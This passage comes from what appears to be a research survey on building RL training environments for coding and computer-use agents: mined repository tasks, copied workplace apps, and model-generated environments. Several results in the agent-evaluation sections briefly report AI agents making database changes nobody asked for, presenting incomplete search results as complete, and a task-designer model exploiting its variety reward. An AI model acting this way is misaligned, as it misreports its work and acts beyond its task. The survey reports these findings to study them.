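Missing tests rule out even more material, since 71% of the pull requests in the first table had none. Models can write the tests, and the results were fairly good in one small check, where four doctoral students audited 100 Scale-SWE tasks and found 94 valid. *CodeMidas* (2026) proposes building tasks from the code itself rather than from issues or pull requests. Licences are harder to work around. SWE-rebench V2, Scale-SWE and the pipeline in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) all take only permissively licensed code, which excludes other projects even if they have good tests.

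Another problem with public code is that a model may have read the fix during pretraining. It could then pass by remembering the answer and learn little about debugging. Builders mostly guard against a different overlap, between training tasks and benchmarks. For example, SWE-Gym avoids SWE-bench's repositories, and the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing training tasks whose text closely matches a benchmark's. Using only changes newer than the model's pretraining data would avoid both overlaps, but it would shrink the supply. SWE-Universe drew on five years of pull requests, which yielded an average of about 160,000 tasks a year.

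Tasks in finished pools can also become unusable. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) leaves out 31 SWE-Gym tasks because their containers are no longer available. Fu and colleagues could use only 18,800 of SWE-rebench's 21,300 tasks because the reference solutions for the rest would not run on their machines.

### What training on the tasks gains

Most of the published gains come from supervised training of small models on a stronger model's successful attempts. The usual test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python issues that people have checked. Zhao and colleagues raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on it from 22% to 64% by training the model on attempts at 25,000 Scale-SWE tasks. The same training method gave 54.8% with SWE-Gym and 54.6% with SWE-smith. SWE-smith has 20 times as many tasks as SWE-Gym, so the number of tasks alone evidently did not determine the score.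 It is less clear what did, because SWE-smith's bugs are both artificial and concentrated in few repositories, and Scale-SWE supplied both more variety than SWE-Gym and ten times as many tasks.

Fu and colleagues compared OpenSWE and the older SWE-rebench, two pools of real changes from thousands of repositories. With the same harness, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.4% after training on OpenSWE and 50.2% after training on SWE-rebench. The gap was much smaller for a 72-billion-parameter model, which scored 66.0% and 63.4%. Training the larger model on both pools gave 68.0%, so adding SWE-rebench still helped. Liang and colleagues trained a small model on 400 successful attempts from SWE-Next and another on 400 from R2E-Gym. The models scored 8.2% and 7.8%, a difference of two issues out of 500, which is too small to mean much.

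There is less evidence for reinforcement learning itself. Chen and colleagues used SWE-Universe tasks to raise a 30-billion-parameter model's score on a multilingual version of SWE-bench from about 32% to 42%. They first removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for the model. Badertdinov and colleagues built their pool of tasks for reinforcement learning but did not run any such training, citing the infrastructure it would need.

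Reflection used tasks built from software repositories in a large reinforcement learning run, which generated over 100 million attempts across all its domains. Although hundreds of thousands of mined tasks existed, the company supplemented seven public collections, including SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and Scale-SWE, with tasks it bought from vendors and built with its own pipeline. It then discarded tasks that had unclear instructions or weak tests, or that a reference model solved reliably.

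### From single fixes to long assignments

A typical mined task is small. In SWE-rebench V2, the median reference solution changes 34 lines in three files. Professional engineers also plan features, review other people's code and work on a project for weeks, and environment builders have started to cover more of that work. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments now include GitHub, the issue tracker Linear and a code editor, as a real workplace does. MiniMax turns some pull requests into bug-fixing tasks and others into code review tasks.

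Builders make tasks longer in several ways. According to *SWE-Nexus* (2026), FeatureBench traces which code the tests run and uses this to reconstruct features that developers added over several pull requests. Reflection has an agent remove a substantial feature and its tests from a working repository, then asks a model to rebuild the feature. In *DeNovoSWE* (2026), a model builds a whole repository from its documentation. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes environments in which a model rebuilds popular open-source projects in other programming languages.

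Long assignments are much scarcer than bug fixes and take more tokens to build. *ProgramGym* (2026), where the model has to reproduce an entire program, has 1,648 tasks. Building them used 137 billion tokens, or about 83 million per task, whereas the SWE-rebench V2 agent used about 215,000 to set up a repository. Much of the work on ProgramGym went into tests, since a whole program has far more behaviour to check than a bug fix. Each task has 404 test cases on average, which together run about 73% of the program's code. Benchmarks of long assignments are smaller still. *MemTrace* (2026) lists 113 tasks in DeepSWE and 48 in SWE-EVO, two of which failed validation.

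Even with more tests, the reward doesn't measure how well the code is designed. Suppose one model corrects the leap-year rule in the date library's central function, while another pastes the corrected rule into five different files. Both pass every test, so GRPO gives them the same advantage, but the next developer to change the rule will have to find all five copies. PASS_TO_PASS tests check that existing behavior still works, but they don't measure how easy the code will be to change. Badertdinov and colleagues plan to add automatic measures of speed and memory use, but neither would detect the duplicated code.

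Longer assignments might test design indirectly. SWE-Milestone, another benchmark in *MemTrace*, divides seven long projects into 98 graded stages. If a model must build each stage on its own earlier code, a poor design should make the later stages harder to pass. But the penalty would come late, and basic GRPO would apply it to every step of the attempt, including the good ones.

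## Copies of workplace software for training computer-use agents

To train a computer-use agent, a model that operates software through its screens or programming interface, builders usually write a working copy of an application such as Slack, Salesforce or Gmail and fill it with invented people, messages and orders. These applications run on their owners' servers, so builders can't download and run their code, as builders of coding tasks can with a project's old code.

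### Why companies avoid live sites

GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so every attempt has to start from the same state. If the first attempt cancels a hotel booking on a live site, the second finds no booking to cancel. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers can't read the internal records of everyday phone apps to see whether a transfer went through, set those records to a chosen starting state, or duplicate them for parallel attempts. Many actions are also irreversible, and a model learning by trial and error would send real messages and spend real money.

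Content on live sites also changes. The cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city today may be gone tomorrow, and a grader that stored it as the answer would then mark correct answers wrong. The builder of a copy chooses the listings and so knows the answer. *TimeWarp* (2026) keeps several versions of the same copied sites, so researchers can test how agents handle changes without waiting for live sites to change.

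Training also creates more traffic than most site owners will tolerate. The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025), reprinted from The New York Times, quotes Div Garg, whose startup AGI has copied Airbnb and Gmail. He says that AI companies want to run thousands of agents at once and a real website would block them. *Weblica* (2026) reports that WebGym, an earlier project that trained agents on live sites, ran into timeouts and bot detection.

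In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction that kept the assistant out of Amazon accounts, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw it out on August 4. Federal hacking law applies to the person who accesses a computer, and the judges decided that this person was the shopper (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Comet runs on the shopper's machine, while Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send back instructions without connecting to Amazon. The appeals court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and has sent the case back to the district court.

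The ruling probably doesn't help a company that wants to train on Amazon's site, because a training run has no shopper and its browsers would run on the company's own servers. Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service, and site owners can block agents by technical means. The Information reports that many websites treated shopping agents as bots and blocked them.

Copying a site carries legal risks. United Airlines sent Garg's company a takedown notice over a near-perfect replica of its website that included its name and logo. Garg renamed the site "Fly Unified", removed the logo and expects no further trouble. Robin Feldman, a law professor quoted in the same article, thinks such copies could infringe copyright, though courts may end up allowing them. Owners can also make copying harder. Kourabi and Patel report that Google has done so by tightening its limits on scraping products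 such as Gmail.

### How builders make a copy

Suppose a customer called Dana Reyes writes to say that the company's office has moved, and the task is to update the customer record. The environment needs a mail application and a customer database. A builder could make it as follows:

1. **Interface.** Developers rebuild the screens that the task needs, such as the inbox, the customer search and the edit form. Wu and colleagues took this approach with a simulated phone that has 28 apps. It responds to taps and typing as a phone would, but has none of the companies' real servers behind it.
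2. **Back end.** The buttons have to work. When the agent saves the new address, the database must store it, and a later search must find it.
3. **Seeded data.** The builder invents customers, past orders and old emails. A second customer called D. Reyes and an earlier email with a different address would make the task more realistic, because the agent would have to work out which record and which message to use.
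4. **Reset.** A program saves this starting state and restores it before each attempt. Every parallel attempt gets its own session, so that one agent's edits don't appear on another's screen.
5. **Task.** The builder writes the instruction, for example "Reyes has moved offices, please update our records", and confirms that someone can complete it.
6. **Grader.** After the attempt, a program compares the final database with the expected one. The address should match the new email and the message may now be marked as read, but nothing else should have changed.

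The data seeded in a copy can determine how useful it is. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online seller of computer parts, built by the data company Surge AI. It has more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including customers, warranties and promotions, and many questions require the agent to combine several types. The builders deliberately included conflicting timestamps, incomplete records and a search function that returns at most ten results without warning that there are more. When GPT-5.2 was asked for all November orders of a product, its search returned exactly ten, the oldest from November 18, and it reported them as the full list. If the copy had contained only eight matching orders, the same search would have found them all, and the model's failure to check for more would have gone unnoticed.

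Resetting the software has to take little time and computing power, because training resets it for every attempt. Wu and colleagues store products, posts and other public content in a layer that the agent can't change, and save only the part that it can change. Each simulated phone uses about 400 megabytes of memory and starts in about 3 seconds, compared with 4.5 gigabytes and 78 seconds for the Android emulator used in an older benchmark, AndroidWorld. One server can therefore run hundreds of phones. *CUA-Gym* uses the same mail application for many tasks by loading it with different starting data, such as an empty inbox or a large backlog.

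Builders can also use a program to vary a task's wording, names, amounts and starting data, which turns the 416 task templates in *MobileGym* into over 27,000 distinct tasks. This makes it harder for a model to memorise answers, but tasks that differ only in these details, such as updating the addresses of different customers, teach much the same skill.

Comparing the whole database also catches damage that a narrower check would miss. Wu and colleagues compare the phone's complete state before and after each attempt. They tested nine models, which made changes the task didn't call for in 4.7% to 14.5% of attempts. More capable models didn't reliably make fewer of these changes, and the rate differed almost twofold between models with similar success rates. A judge that sees only screenshots would miss many of these changes, since they may never appear on screen.

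Some tasks end in an answer and don't change the database. In *MobileGym*, the agent enters such answers in a form with separate fields for numbers, dates and choices, so the grader doesn't have to find them in a paragraph of text. Mehta and colleagues use a model to judge the agent's response against a list of criteria written by experts. The training score is the share of criteria the response meets, but the reported pass rate counts only responses that meet all of them.

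### Mercor's worlds, apps and tasks

In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, a data company that builds environments, divides an environment into worlds, apps and tasks. A world, in this narrower sense, is the messages, slides, documents and spreadsheets that a real project would produce, without the software. The apps are copies of products such as Salesforce, ServiceNow and Microsoft 365. The tasks are instructions with their graders.

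For one legal environment, lawyers from large firms wrote a scenario based on a project they had worked on. They outlined its emails, messages and files, down to the file sizes. Models helped write the contents, which Mercor loaded into a copy of Google Workspace. In one task, the agent has to work out the maximum liability of an oil tanker company from the files. Experts also write the grading criteria. To test the criteria, Mercor has a model attempt a task ten times, and people and automated systems check whether the scores match the quality of the work.

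By this account, the scarce part is expert judgement about what a realistic project contains and what counts as good work, which is also what Mercor sells. Foody says that models can do much of the filling of a world but can't reliably write criteria for their own mistakes. He estimates that they might get half of the criteria right.

Foody also points out that most copies have no coworkers. People typically tell Foody that 60 or 70% of their tasks involve other people, but Foody estimates that about 1% of evaluations test this. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of 175 tasks at a simulated software firm, does include simulated colleagues. Builders can add some interaction with coworkers by combining applications. In one example from Kourabi and Patel, an agent halfway through a coding task gets a request on Slack to change the feature.

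### What the agent sees

An agent can work with the same copy in three ways, and the choice affects how much of the application the builder has to reproduce.

| View | The agent receives | The agent sends | The copy needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | An image of the screen | Clicks at a position, typing, scrolling | Realistic screens and a working back end |
| Page structure | A text description of the buttons, fields and contents | A click or entry on a named element | Working pages, with less attention to appearance |
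| Tool calls | Data returned by a function | A function name and its inputs | Functions and a database, but no screens |

An agent that works from screenshots can use almost any program, including business software with no programming interface. But screenshots take up a lot of a model's context, so *CUA-Gym* keeps only the recent ones and replaces older ones with short placeholders.

Page structure is more compact but leaves out information that appears only in images. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), which trains agents on page structure, had to exclude test tasks that depended on that information. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of 20 copied web applications, adds audio and video to the page description and gives agents functions to transcribe speech and extract frames.

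An agent that uses tool calls doesn't have to find the right button, but it still has to work out what the instruction refers to. Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) describes Calendar Gym, which reproduces Google Calendar's programming interface through more than 25 tools. In one scenario, the agent must give Alice access to Bob's project calendar, and the grader queries the final database to check that she has permission to edit it. Agents succeeded 89% of the time when the instruction gave the calendar's exact identifier and 41% when it described the calendar in ordinary language. Bob has several calendars with similar names, and agents picked the first match without checking, looked up the same calendar repeatedly, or invented an identifier.

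Turing also sorted 500 failed tool calls by type of error. The agent chose the wrong tool in 23% of them. In 51%, it chose the right tool but entered the wrong inputs, for example by leaving out the calendar or asking for the role of "admin" when the role is named "owner" in the system.

The wording of tasks therefore matters as much as the software. If builders always supply identifiers because this makes tasks easier to write and grade, the model never practises the part that agents found hardest. The easier tasks would also provide less training signal, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all pass or all fail. If every task had the average pass rate, all eight attempts would pass in about 39% of groups with exact identifiers, whereas only about 1.5% of groups with ordinary descriptions would be all passes or all fails.

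### What $20,000 and $300,000 buy

Kourabi and Patel put the typical price of a website copy at about $20,000. Firms hire overseas developers to reproduce the screens of sites such as DoorDash, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of copies to develop its ChatGPT agent. A company buys a copy once and can reuse it to train later models. One person interviewed by Barber and Denain mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. This figure is one person's recollection, so it is a better guide to the rough size of the price difference than to the usual price of such a copy.

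The extra money probably pays for behaviour that a visitor doesn't notice at first. A food delivery copy needs menus, a basket and a checkout page. A copy of Slack needs channels, threads, search, file sharing and permissions for many users, and a message sent by one user has to reach the others. It also needs months of plausible conversation, and the whole copy has to reset correctly. Three hundred website copies at $20,000 each would cost $6 million, the same as twenty copies at $300,000 each. The three hundred would cover more sites, but the twenty could support longer tasks that resemble office work.

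Models can now write copies for far less. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026), a coding agent recreated sites from screenshots for an average of $3.60 each, including the tasks. The results partly support the complaint of a researcher interviewed by Barber and Denain that many copies are buggy and useless. Four graduate students rated the sites' appearance at 4.7 out of 5, and navigation and forms always worked. But search worked on only 81% of the sites tested, and the checking programs judged the outcome correctly for only 76% of tasks. The most common cause of errors was a reset that refilled the database with different random data, so that the stored answer no longer matched. Rerunning the checking programs can find and correct this fault. Another 39 of 136 sites never became usable.

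A bug does more harm in training than in a demonstration. If the save button doesn't work, every attempt in the group fails and the model learns nothing from them. If the fault is intermittent, good work gets a bad score. *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) describes a developer who found that attempts had scored zero when the scoring program timed out. Suppose four of eight attempts deserve to pass, but one of the four gets a zero because of a timeout. Under GRPO, that attempt's advantage changes from +1 to about −0.77, so training makes good work less likely. The developer solved this by excluding such attempts from the group.

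*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* tested whether checking synthetic sites for faults improves training. Agents trained on sites that had passed verification did better on all three outside benchmarks. The largest gains were on WebShop and MiniWoB++, whose sites are more like the training sites.

### Working with the owner or the original program

Some builders train agents on the real program, with all its quirks, instead of a copy. *Gym-Anything* (2026) has AI agents install existing programs, start them and check the screen to confirm that they are in the right state. Kourabi and Patel describe a similar product from the startup HUD, which packages a program in a container and adds a layer that turns the agent's tool calls into actions. Grading may still be difficult if the program's internal records are inaccessible.

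A software maker can provide access to those records. It also knows its product's unusual cases better than an outside developer does. Barber and Denain point to partnerships between Anthropic and Benchling in biology and between OpenAI and the commerce companies Shopify and Stripe. The terms aren't public, but Barber and Denain think it likely that the software companies often help create environments or tasks. Google needs partners less because it owns Docs, Sheets, Drive and Maps.

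Real company records would make a copy more realistic, but they contain information about customers and staff, so builders have mostly looked for substitutes. Surge's annotators wrote records to resemble those of a real retailer, and Chae and colleagues kept personal information out of the interface that their graders use. Mercor's method draws more directly on real work. Its lawyers rewrite actual projects as scenarios, which leaves out the original documents but relies on the lawyers to remove any other confidential details. Google has records of how hundreds of millions of people use its products. Kourabi and Patel expect it to train on that behaviour eventually, and see internal politics as a bigger obstacle than the technology.

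### Whether skills carry over to other software

A high score on the copy itself is of little use if the agent fails elsewhere. Several teams have trained on copies and tested on software that the model hadn't trained on:

| Training environments | Model | Outside test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CUA-Gym* | Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | WebArena | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| *CUA-Gym* | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | WebArena | 54.0% | 56.0% |
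| Chae and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | WebArena-Lite | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| Chae and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Live websites | 13.2% | 20.5% |
| Chae and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Live websites | 11.4% | 24.6% |
| Mehta and colleagues | GLM 4.6 | Retail customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Mehta and colleagues | GLM 4.6 | Toolathlon (32 applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

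All the scores rose, but most of these tests measure transfer from one copy to another. WebArena, for example, consists of self-hosted sites. Only Chae and colleagues' tests on live websites and a separate experiment by Wu and colleagues on real phones measure transfer from a copy to an application that people use.

Wu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with GRPO on simulated phones. Its success rate on 256 new task templates rose by 12.8 percentage points. They then ran 59 of the tasks on real phones, where the model kept 95.1% of its improvement on the same tasks in simulation. The result is encouraging for copies that closely match the original. Wu and colleagues call it an existence proof because it covers one model and a selected set of tasks.

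Chae and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on 97 recreated sites, none of which appeared in the tests. They used supervised training on successful attempts and left reinforcement learning for later work. On live websites, the Qwen model's score rose by about 7 points and the Llama model's by about 13. Both models improved on easy and medium tasks, but the Qwen model did slightly worse on hard ones. Training on a collection of existing recordings raised the Llama model's score on live sites almost as much, to 24.1%, although Chae and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the recordings and the test. They dropped 80 of the 300 test tasks because some sites block agents, so the result applies only to sites that allow them.

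Tests on real software also have weaker graders. Chae and colleagues needed a model to judge attempts on live sites. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes using a model judge on physical phones too, where testers can't see the internal state of other companies' apps. Wu and colleagues checked a judge of this kind against the true state of their simulated phones and found that it was wrong 10.2% of the time.

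*CUA-Gym* reports gains that depend heavily on the benchmark. Training on about 10,900 tasks from more than 80 environments, a mix of web copies and desktop programs, raised the larger model's score by 10.4 points on OSWorld-Verified, which tests desktop work, but by only 2 points on WebArena. The smaller model gained 7.6 and 3.7 points, respectively. WebArena is the better measure of transfer because OSWorld-Verified includes spreadsheet and code-editing tasks in the same kinds of programs as the training pool. Some of the improvement may also come from imitation, because the team first prepared successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 for supervised training.

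Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6 on 1,000 customer support tasks, with 16 attempts at each. On 150 held-out tasks in the same simulated company, its pass rate rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. The gains on outside benchmarks were smaller but consistent, and the number of Toolathlon tasks the model passed in all three runs rose from 10 to 19. The researchers attribute the gains to the environment's quality and realism, which are also Surge's selling points. They didn't train a second model on a simpler version of the company, so the experiment can't separate the effect of realism from that of practice with tools. In Mercor's experiment, which has the same limitation, training on 1,800 tasks with about $500,000 of computing raised GLM 4.7's score on corporate law tasks from 4.7% to 26.6%. Foody says the model also improved on tests without Mercor's copied applications.

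These studies support training on copies that work and have reliable graders, and even inexpensive copies can help small models on live sites. But none of the studies compared a $20,000 copy with a $300,000 copy of the same product, so they don't yet show how much a buyer gains from the more faithful one.

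## Environments written or simulated by AI models

The recreated websites in Chae and colleagues' experiment cost $3.60 each because a model wrote them, but each one copied a real site. Other teams have programs or models invent the software, data, tasks and graders instead of copying an original. There are four ways to do this. A program can fill in puzzle templates. A model can write a working application, or simulate one by making up its responses. A model can also keep writing new environments for a learner and adjust them as the learner improves.

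### Puzzle generators

An ordinary program can generate puzzles without an AI model. For example, it can pick a random word, insert it into an instruction to spell the word backwards, and reverse it to get the answer key. Each run gives a new task, and longer words make the task harder. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators of this kind, for algebra, logic, graphs, games and other subjects. *TRON* (2026) extends the method to visual reasoning, with 520 environments that draw their own images.

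The program works out the answer as it creates each puzzle, so the puzzles need little filtering and making more takes almost no effort. The main work is writing the generators, so the number of generators is a better measure of the library than the number of puzzles, which is practically unlimited.

Stojanovski and colleagues trained small models with GRPO and tested them on kinds of puzzle they had not been trained on. A Qwen model trained only on algorithmic puzzles improved from 24% to 53% on algebra puzzles and from 1% to 23% on geometry puzzles. Some of the geometry gain may come from learning how to present an answer, since the model already solved 48.5% of MATH, a standard set of competition problems, before this training.

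The gains on tests outside the library depended on the model. After training on the library's mathematics puzzles, the Qwen model improved to 58.2% on MATH, while a Llama model of the same size improved only from 45.1% to 46.2%. Both gained half a point on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but this is less than the standard error.

### Applications written by a model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, describe a pipeline that turned a list of 100 popular website names into 1,000 small applications with 10,000 tasks. It works as follows:

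1. **Scenarios.** A model invents applications, such as an online shop or a travel planner. Filters keep those that create and change records, remove near-duplicates and limit how many can come from one category.
2. **Tasks.** The model writes ten things that a user of each application might want done.
3. **Database.** The model designs the tables that the tasks require and fills them with invented records, so that every task should be possible from the start.
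4. **Tools.** The model lists the functions an agent will need and then writes them. The average application has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.
5. **Grader.** A program compares the database before and after each attempt. A judging model reads that comparison along with the record of the attempt and makes the final decision.

The pipeline runs the code it has generated and returns any errors to the model, which gets up to five tries to fix them. Model calls cost about $57 per 100 samples, which suggests roughly 57 cents per application.

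The applications can run and still contain bugs. Two judging models reviewed 100 of them and flagged bugs in 74% and 83%, respectively. Many of these bugs affect only unusual inputs, but the models also rated 14% and 12% of the tasks as impossible to complete. Only about 4% of training attempts ended in an environment error. GPT-5 both wrote the applications and judged the attempts, so the same mistake about how a business works could affect both.

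*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) applies stricter filters to a smaller collection of text games. A coding agent writes each game's rules, decides what the player can see and adds a program that generates levels. The pipeline discards games that crash or whose levels can't be won. A weaker and a stronger model then play each remaining game, and the pipeline discards those where the weaker model consistently scores higher, because the scores probably don't reflect skill. Of 100 themes, 65 produced a game that passed, and the team kept 36 for variety and suitable difficulty. Each environment cost $4.12 on average. Of the themes that people first reviewed and edited, 80% produced a game that passed, compared with 60% of those that a model wrote alone.

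The team used the games to compare ways of improving an agent, mostly by rewriting its prompt or code, and did no reinforcement learning. Methods that added about 8 points on six of the games added only about 3 across all 36.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a pipeline that produces tasks with Wei's asymmetry, hard to solve but easy to check. An agent collects data on a subject such as travel, stores it in a database and writes tools for querying it. The agent then writes a simple task, a program that solves it and a program that checks the solution. The solving program can get data only through the tools, which ensures that a model could solve the task the same way. If the check fails, the agent revises one of the two programs. It then makes the task harder, step by step, and adds tools where necessary.

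One resulting task asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. The price of the second night's hotel determines how much the traveller can spend on meals and tickets that day. A model has to search through many combinations, but a program can check a finished itinerary almost instantly.

DeepSeek then trained on the tasks and kept those that its model passed at least once in 100 attempts, which removes impossible tasks and some very hard ones. This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone substantially improved the model on three outside tool-use benchmarks, while training only on search and coding did not, even though those environments use real tools.

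### Software simulated by a model

A model can also simulate the software, reading each of the agent's actions and writing what the screen would show or the tool would return. Nobody has to program the application, but the simulator has no database to keep its answers consistent.

Suppose a shop has three monitors in stock and the agent orders two. In an application written as code, the order function subtracts two from the stock figure, and every later search returns one. A model simulating the shop has to infer the stock from the transcript, and forty steps later it may report three monitors, or a product that never existed. It may also respond differently to the same action in two attempts from the same group. GRPO would then reinforce one attempt because the simulator happened to respond favorably, not because the agent acted better. Code can also contain errors, such as an order function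 that omits the subtraction, but the same error occurs every time, so a builder can find and fix it.

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, mostly at Meta, 2025) describes DreamGym, a simulator designed to limit such inventions. After each action, the simulator receives the task, the history of the attempt and the most similar steps from a store of earlier attempts, which initially holds recordings from real software. It reasons about what the action would do, then writes the next state and a score. The states are short lists of the elements on a page, without the underlying web code. The team trained the simulator on public recordings of agents, to which a model had added explanations of why each action led to the next state.

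DreamGym also writes new tasks. It looks for tasks that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and generates harder variations of them.

Agents trained with DreamGym did over 30% better on WebArena than those trained by any of the alternatives. In settings where training in the real environment was possible but expensive, DreamGym matched the results of that training without using the real environment. Training first in simulation and then in the real environment gave results over 40% better than training only in the real one, while using less than a tenth as much real data. Chen and colleagues argue that training doesn't require perfect realism as long as the experience is varied and actions have sensible consequences.

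A simulator has no fixed number of environments, and most of its cost comes from running it, because each action requires a model call. Wang and colleagues ran 1,024 attempts per training step with up to 20 turns each, so a single step could require 20,480 simulator calls.

They also compared the two approaches by training one set of models on their coded applications and another with GPT-5 simulating the responses, using the same tasks and tools for both. The table gives the results for a model with 8 billion parameters.

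| Outside test | Before training | Simulated by GPT-5 | Written as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 (calling functions) | 53.8 | 52.5 | 65.9 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 26.4 | 31.3 | 33.5 |
| MCP-Universe (real online tools) | 6.7 | 6.2 | 11.2 |

Code also did better on all three tests with a smaller and a larger model, though sometimes by less than a point. This is good evidence against using an unprepared general-purpose model to simulate software, but weaker evidence against DreamGym, because GPT-5 had neither DreamGym's special training nor its store of real examples.

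### A model that writes environments for a learner

The methods above mostly produce a fixed collection of environments, which becomes less useful as the model learns to solve them. *GenEnv* (2025) trains the simulator along with the agent, and rewards the simulator for producing tasks that match the agent's current ability. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to environments written as code, with one model acting as both designer and solver.

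As designer, the model reads a document from a collection of mathematics and science texts, along with notes on earlier environments that proved useful. It writes a game in Python and a hint that helps without giving away the answer. A program discards games that crash. As solver, the model then attempts each game 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. The designer's reward depends on the difference:

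r_D = (mean score with the hint) − (mean score without it)

In one game, the hint raised the mean score from 0.30 to 0.65, a difference of 0.35. The difference is close to zero if the solver already wins every time or if the game is impossible, so the designer gains most from games just beyond the solver's reach. The training reward also includes a bonus for games that the solver wins about half the time. The designer and solver share the same weights, which GRPO updates for both roles.

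A run lasts 400 rounds and replaces its 24 games every four rounds, for a total of about 2,400 games. The designer learned to reveal less, and the share of physics games that printed the necessary formula at the start fell from 25% to 5%. But even late in the run, the solver's pass rate was between 20% and 80% on only about a third of the games.

Training raised the average score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight held-out tests from 50.2 to 58.3. When Liu and colleagues removed both the designer's training and its notes on past games, the model averaged 40.5 after training, well below its untrained score. Training on badly designed environments can therefore make a model worse as well as waste computing power.

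A second version writes small sets of tools and pairs them with a simulated user who gives one instruction at a time. It raised the same model's scores on three tool-use benchmarks by 3.6 to 13.9 points. The largest gain was on the benchmark whose tasks most resemble the generated ones.

### How much of a training pool is machine-made

DeepSeek's report on V3.2 breaks down the tasks it used to train the model as an agent:

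| Kind of task | Tasks | Environment | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | Real search tools | Written by models |
| Software engineering | 24,667 | Real repositories | Taken from existing sources |
| Problems solved by running code | 5,908 | Real code notebook | Taken from existing sources |
| General planning | 4,417 | Written by models | Written by models |

Models wrote the instructions for 64% of these 85,267 tasks but the environments for only 5%. The synthetic share of the pool therefore depends on whether one counts tasks or environments.

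Search tasks are especially easy to generate automatically, because models can write the questions from existing documents, as in Webscale-RL. DeepSeek had one agent explore an obscure subject and write a question, then had several others try to answer it. It kept the question if a checking agent confirmed the original answer and found all the others wrong. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes an automatic pipeline that supplies data for every stage of training without human annotation. *QUEST* (2026) also relies on synthetic tasks, and its largest model had the best overall results among recent open-weight research agents on eight benchmarks.

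Tencent, another Chinese technology company, combines generated tasks with real files. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) describes 16,665 environments from 40 professional fields. Experts outline a workflow, such as marking a class test and explaining the common errors. An agent then finds suitable files on the web, and a model writes tasks and grading criteria from facts in those files. Supervised training on attempts at these tasks raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GDPval, the benchmark of office tasks, from 79.4 to 82.4. Agents similarly built SWE-Universe's coding environments from real code changes.

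### New tasks or near-copies

Environments seem unlikely to stay scarce if a working application costs less than a dollar to generate. The usual objection is that a model can only write variations on what it already knows, so training on a thousand generated applications may help little more than training on a hundred.

Some of the evidence favours automation. A model can write tasks that it can't reliably solve. DeepSeek tested models on 50 of its generated planning tasks. The model that had written the tasks passed 12% at the first try, while GPT-5 passed 62%. A model can also write environments that contradict what it has learned. Eight of the 36 games in *AutoEnv* reverse familiar meanings, for example by making poison restore health. Wang and colleagues found no duplicated functions across their applications, and the variety of subjects kept growing as they added more applications. Training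 on ten applications made their model worse, but training on 100 improved it and training on 526 improved it further.

Environments with different code can still exercise the same skill. Most of the generated applications store, find and update records, whatever the business. In the 8-billion-parameter experiment, training raised scores by 26.7 points on the simplest BFCLv3 tasks but by only 1.1 points on the hardest. Huang and colleagues also warn of diminishing returns from just adding more varied environments.

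SPADE gives the most direct evidence of near-copies. Without the collection of documents, the designer wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. By a standard measure of variety, 100 of its games were equivalent to about 4 distinct ones, compared with 68 when it had the documents. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ivison in which a designer without outside material settled on a handful of nearly identical programs. Rewarding variety didn't solve the problem, because the model learned to exploit the reward.

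Tencent's team found a similar difference in office tasks. They built matching workspaces from the same outlines, some with files from the web and some with files written by a model. The workspaces with web files had 5.4 times as many files and 2.4 times as many file types, and were 13 times as large. The relevant facts in the model-written workspaces were mostly in a few obvious files, so an agent had less searching to do.

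SPADE's comparisons provide a partial test of the objection from Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize that generating tasks by program reduces their variety. They include the 400 puzzle environments that people engineered for *RLVE* (2025). Four of the eight tests are puzzles from Reasoning Gym, and the other four cover competition mathematics (two tests), science questions and programming. These are the averages for the 30-billion-parameter model:

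| Training environments | Mathematics, science and programming | Reasoning Gym puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2 | 38.3 |
| *RLVE* | 59.8 | 46.3 |
| Fixed pool written by GPT-5.5 | 62.4 | 43.6 |
| SPADE without documents | 63.3 | 43.8 |
| SPADE | 65.1 | 51.5 |

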